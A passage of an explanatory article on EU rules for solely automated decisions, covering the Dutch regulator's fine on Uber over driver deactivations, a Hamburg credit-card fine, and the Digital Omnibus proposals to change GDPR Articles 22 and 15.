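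Uber has appealed, and no court had given a final ruling when the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarised the case on 8 October 2026. PPC Land reports that Uber's challenges to the 2023 and 2024 fines are also pending. It cites an analysis finding that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far have been annulled or are being contested. The Swiss group PersonalData.io, which helped the French drivers seek data about the algorithmic decisions, is preparing a class action for compensation.

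### No review and no adequate information

The AP found that Uber breached Article 22 because no human took part in the decisions, and Article 13 because it didn't tell drivers enough about the automated decision-making. The Article 13 finding is mainly about notice of how the system works. According to a report by the news service MLex, cited by Kaamel, the AP also considered the reasons given for individual deactivations insufficient, which made it hard for drivers to understand and challenge the deactivations.

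Better explanations alone would not have spared Uber the fine, because its decisions would still have been solely automated even if it had sent each driver the disputed route, a map of the shorter one and the amount he had overcharged. If an employee had genuinely considered every suspension, Article 22 would not have applied, but a driver might still have received only a one-line message telling him that his account was closed.

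The public summaries don't divide the fine between the two violations. Kaamel adds that the AP didn't mention in its announcement whether Uber relied on one of the exceptions in Article 22, such as the one for decisions necessary for the contract with the driver. Both details might be in the full decision, which the AP had not published when Kaamel wrote.

The AP didn't have to decide how much a reviewer must understand, because it found that no human had reviewed the decisions. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being." That is a low standard if the employee sees only a name and the words "suspected fraud". To review a suspected detour, the employee would need at least the trip, the route the software expected and the route the driver took. The employee could then check within a minute or two whether roadworks had closed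 the shorter road.

Low ratings are a different problem, because the rule is easy to understand and the ratings themselves may not be. Karim, an invented driver, has 100 ratings: 90 of five stars and ten of one star. His average is:

(90 × 5 + 10 × 1) ÷ 100 = 4.60

If the company removes drivers whose average rating is below 4.65, everyone can see why the software removed Karim. But four of his one-star ratings came on the same evening, when the app sent him to the wrong side of a railway station and his passengers had to walk in the rain. Without those four, his average would be 456 ÷ 96 = 4.75, and he would keep his account. A reviewer who has only the average and the threshold can confirm that the software applied the rule correctly. To find out whether Karim did anything wrong, she needs the individual ratings, their dates and any comments, and some passengers will have left no comment.

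### A fine over unexplained credit card refusals

Hamburg's data protection commissioner dealt more directly with missing reasons in 2025, when it fined a financial company €492,000. Software had refused credit cards to several customers with good credit records, and the company didn't give them adequate information when they asked why.

The customers' good records made the refusals puzzling, as CK's good credit standing had in Austria. Unlike someone with several unpaid loans, a customer with a clean record may have no idea why a bank refused her or what to correct, and she may even suspect discrimination when the real cause is a typing error in her address.

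Companies have also faced orders to stop or change their practices, which may matter more than a modest fine. PPC Land reports that in August 2026 a Berlin court upheld a regulator's order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting potential customers.

### The Dutch authority's guidance

In March 2025, well before it fined Uber, the AP opened a consultation on draft guidance about meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions. According to PPC Land, the draft required assessors to have genuine authority to overrule the algorithm and to use that authority when a case warrants it.

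The duty to use that authority is the draft's strongest indication that employees need reasons, though this is only an inference. An employee will probably need to know what triggered an unusual fraud signal to recognise that it is wrong.

In April 2026 the AP opened another consultation, on the right to an explanation. The draft covers the boundary between general and specific explanations and how far trade secrets can limit disclosure. The AP addressed reviewers and explanations in separate drafts, much as it separated Uber's two violations.

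At about the same time, the AP published survey results showing that nearly two in five Dutch residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention when an automated system makes a decision about them. This is a problem for any rule that provides human intervention only on request, because people who don't know about the right are unlikely to ask for it.

### The Commission's version of Article 22

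On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. A companion proposal led to the delay of the AI Act's duties. The new Article 22 would not have changed Maria's case, because police screening of passengers has its own rules. It could have affected Jonas and Uber's drivers.

| | Article 22 today | Commission's proposal |
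|---|---|---|
| Starting point | People have the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with significant effects | An organisation may take such a decision, but only if it meets a listed condition |
| Contract | Allowed if necessary for a contract; regulators ask whether a less intrusive method would work | Allowed if necessary for a contract, even if a human could make the decision |
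| Authorising law | Allowed with suitable safeguards | Allowed with suitable safeguards |
| Explicit consent | Allowed | Allowed |
| Safeguards for contract and consent | Human intervention on request, a chance to express a view and to contest the decision | The same |

Critics most often object that the rewriting would turn a prohibition into a permission. This is partly a matter of wording, because "no automated decisions except under these conditions" and "automated decisions only under these conditions" allow the same decisions if the conditions stay the same.

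The wording could still influence judges, because courts usually interpret exceptions to a right narrowly, and a government or company could argue that the new conditions are no longer exceptions. Article 22 would also no longer plainly describe the protection as a person's right. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* describes Article 22 as one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decisions and the proposal as an attempt to weaken it.

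The change to the contract condition has a clearer effect. Today, a phone company that uses an automated system to refuse Jonas has to show that the automation is necessary. If it receives 30 applications a day, a regulator might object that an employee could review the borderline ones. Under the Commission's proposal, the company would need to show only that the decision itself is necessary for the contract, even if an employee could make it. A company can claim this necessity for almost any decision about whether to accept a customer.

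A recital in the proposal contained a smaller protection. If several automated methods work equally well, the organisation should use the less intrusive one. The recital doesn't mention explainability, and "less intrusive" more naturally refers to how much personal data a method uses, though a customer might argue that a points table she can understand is less intrusive than a neural network with the same accuracy.

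### Legal certainty and its price

The Commission defended the change as a way to give companies legal certainty. The complaint behind it is reasonable, because a lender with thousands of applications can't easily predict whether a regulator will find that human decisions would have been practical, or how many employees it would have had to hire before automation became "necessary". The exception for contracts is of little use to a company that can find out whether it applies only after an investigation.

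Some supporters of reform also think that regulators have made the GDPR stricter than its text. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complains that governments were shortening the law while giving more interpretive power to the regulators whose "maximalist readings" had made reform necessary. The complaint is about the data protection reform in general, but the strict reading of "necessary" in the 2018 guidelines is a fair example of what such critics mean.

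The proposal may even help people who want explanations. At present, a company has an incentive to add an employee who does just enough to keep its decisions outside Article 22. If it could automate openly, it might drop this token reviewer, and its customers would then clearly have the right to an explanation that the Court of Justice recognised in Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

The price is that human review would more often come after the decision, and only for people who ask. A simple calculation shows how much this could matter:

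errors corrected = wrong decisions × share reviewed × share of reviewed errors caught

Suppose a lender's software wrongly refuses loans to 100 customers. If employees check every refusal before it takes effect and catch half the errors, they correct 50. If they check only when a customer complains, they may be more likely to catch each error because the customer supplies new facts. But if 10% of the wrongly refused customers complain and employees catch 90% of those errors, they correct only nine.

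Reasons could improve this figure by encouraging the right people to complain. A customer who learns that the lender counted someone else's debt against her knows that she should object. If good explanations raised the share who complain to 30%, employees would correct 27 errors, three times as many as before but still fewer than with an imperfect check of every case. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a right to reasons can't fully replace review before a decision, particularly when so many people don't know they can ask for human review.

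PPC Land suggests that the Uber case would have looked different under the Commission's text. Uber could have argued that stopping suspected fraud was necessary for its contracts with drivers, and the AP could not have objected merely because an employee could have checked first. But Uber would still have owed drivers information, human intervention on request and a chance to contest the suspension. The finding on missing information would therefore probably have stood, but much of the finding on missing human review would have been harder to defend.

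The Platform Work Directive now limits the practical effect of any such change on platform workers, because it requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close an account, whatever Article 22 allows. Borrowers and tenants have no comparable rule.

### How governments dropped the change

The Commission can only propose EU legislation. The Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, and the European Parliament each prepare their own version and must then agree on a final text. On 20 February 2026, the Council's presidency circulated a first compromise, the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (Council of the European Union, 2026).

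The compromise apparently dropped the proposed rewriting of Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), published in March, welcomed the removal of both the changes to the "architecture of Article 22" and the proposals to alter the definition of personal data. If this part of the compromise lasts, Article 22 will keep its present structure, and companies will still have to argue about when automation is necessary.

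After that draft, the presidency issued a revised text, the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), on 21 May. Governments agreed on their position on 21 October, according to the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026). EDRi's account is therefore good evidence about the first compromise, but it can't show what the October mandate, document 14756/26, does with Article 22.

The public dispute over the mandate has centred on provisions other than Article 22. noyb's *AI* (2026) criticises a new Article 88bis that, in noyb's view, would let companies use personal data for AI with almost no restrictions. noyb has brought complaints about automated credit scoring, so it would also have had good reason to object to a weaker Article 22. Its focus on Article 88bis suggests, but doesn't prove, that governments kept to their earlier choice.

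Article 88bis concerns whether a company may use personal data in the context of AI. It would not by itself permit a solely automated refusal, because Article 22 separately restricts decisions based on the result. Article 88bis could still make explanations harder, because reviewers and customers have more possible causes to consider when a model draws on many more kinds of personal data.

Rudl, in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the overall position, while noyb lists Germany among the supporters of the AI provision. Both accounts could be correct if Germany favoured that provision but opposed the package for other reasons.

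Parliament also seems inclined to protect the existing rights. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft in June 2026. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), the text largely keeps the safeguards on people's data rights and automated decisions from an earlier draft. Parliament must still adopt its position, which Rudl expects in February 2027, before it can begin final negotiations with the Council. The Commission takes part in them and could try to revive its version of Article 22, but it would have to persuade both institutions.

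### Access requests as a route to reasons

The right to an explanation in Dun & Bradstreet Austria comes from Article 15, the general right of access to one's data. The Commission proposed letting organisations refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person abused the right for purposes other than data protection. Companies could then give fewer explanations even if Article 22 stayed the same.

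The proposal responds to a real problem for companies. Some people send very broad requests to pressure an employer during a dispute, or in the hope of compensation if the company makes a mistake. But people don't currently have to give a reason for asking. In 2023, the Court of Justice held that a patient could obtain a first copy of his medical records for free even though he wanted to use them against his dentist.

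A narrower right could affect the people who most need an explanation. Drivers who have lost their accounts usually want their income back, and some want compensation, so Uber could say that they were using data protection law to win an employment dispute. Similarly, a rejected borrower wants a loan, and few people ask about the logic of a credit score because they are interested in data protection.

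A driver would have a convincing answer to such a refusal, because the Court of Justice linked the right to an explanation to the rights to express a view and contest an automated decision, which are themselves data protection rights. A driver who wants reasons to challenge his suspension is therefore using Article 15 for one of its recognised purposes, even if he also hopes to earn money again. Legislators could state this expressly and exempt requests about automated decisions from the new ground for refusal.

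Without that exemption, the company would be the first to judge the person's motives. A driver who disagreed could complain to a regulator or go to court, but he would have to do so without knowing why the software had suspended him. CK won a judgment in 2019 and was still trying to get a proper explanation years later. Even a weak ground for refusal can help a company if most customers give up after being refused once.

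The change could also deprive reviewers of useful information, because an applicant who doesn't know which facts counted against her may send only a general complaint that the decision was unfair.
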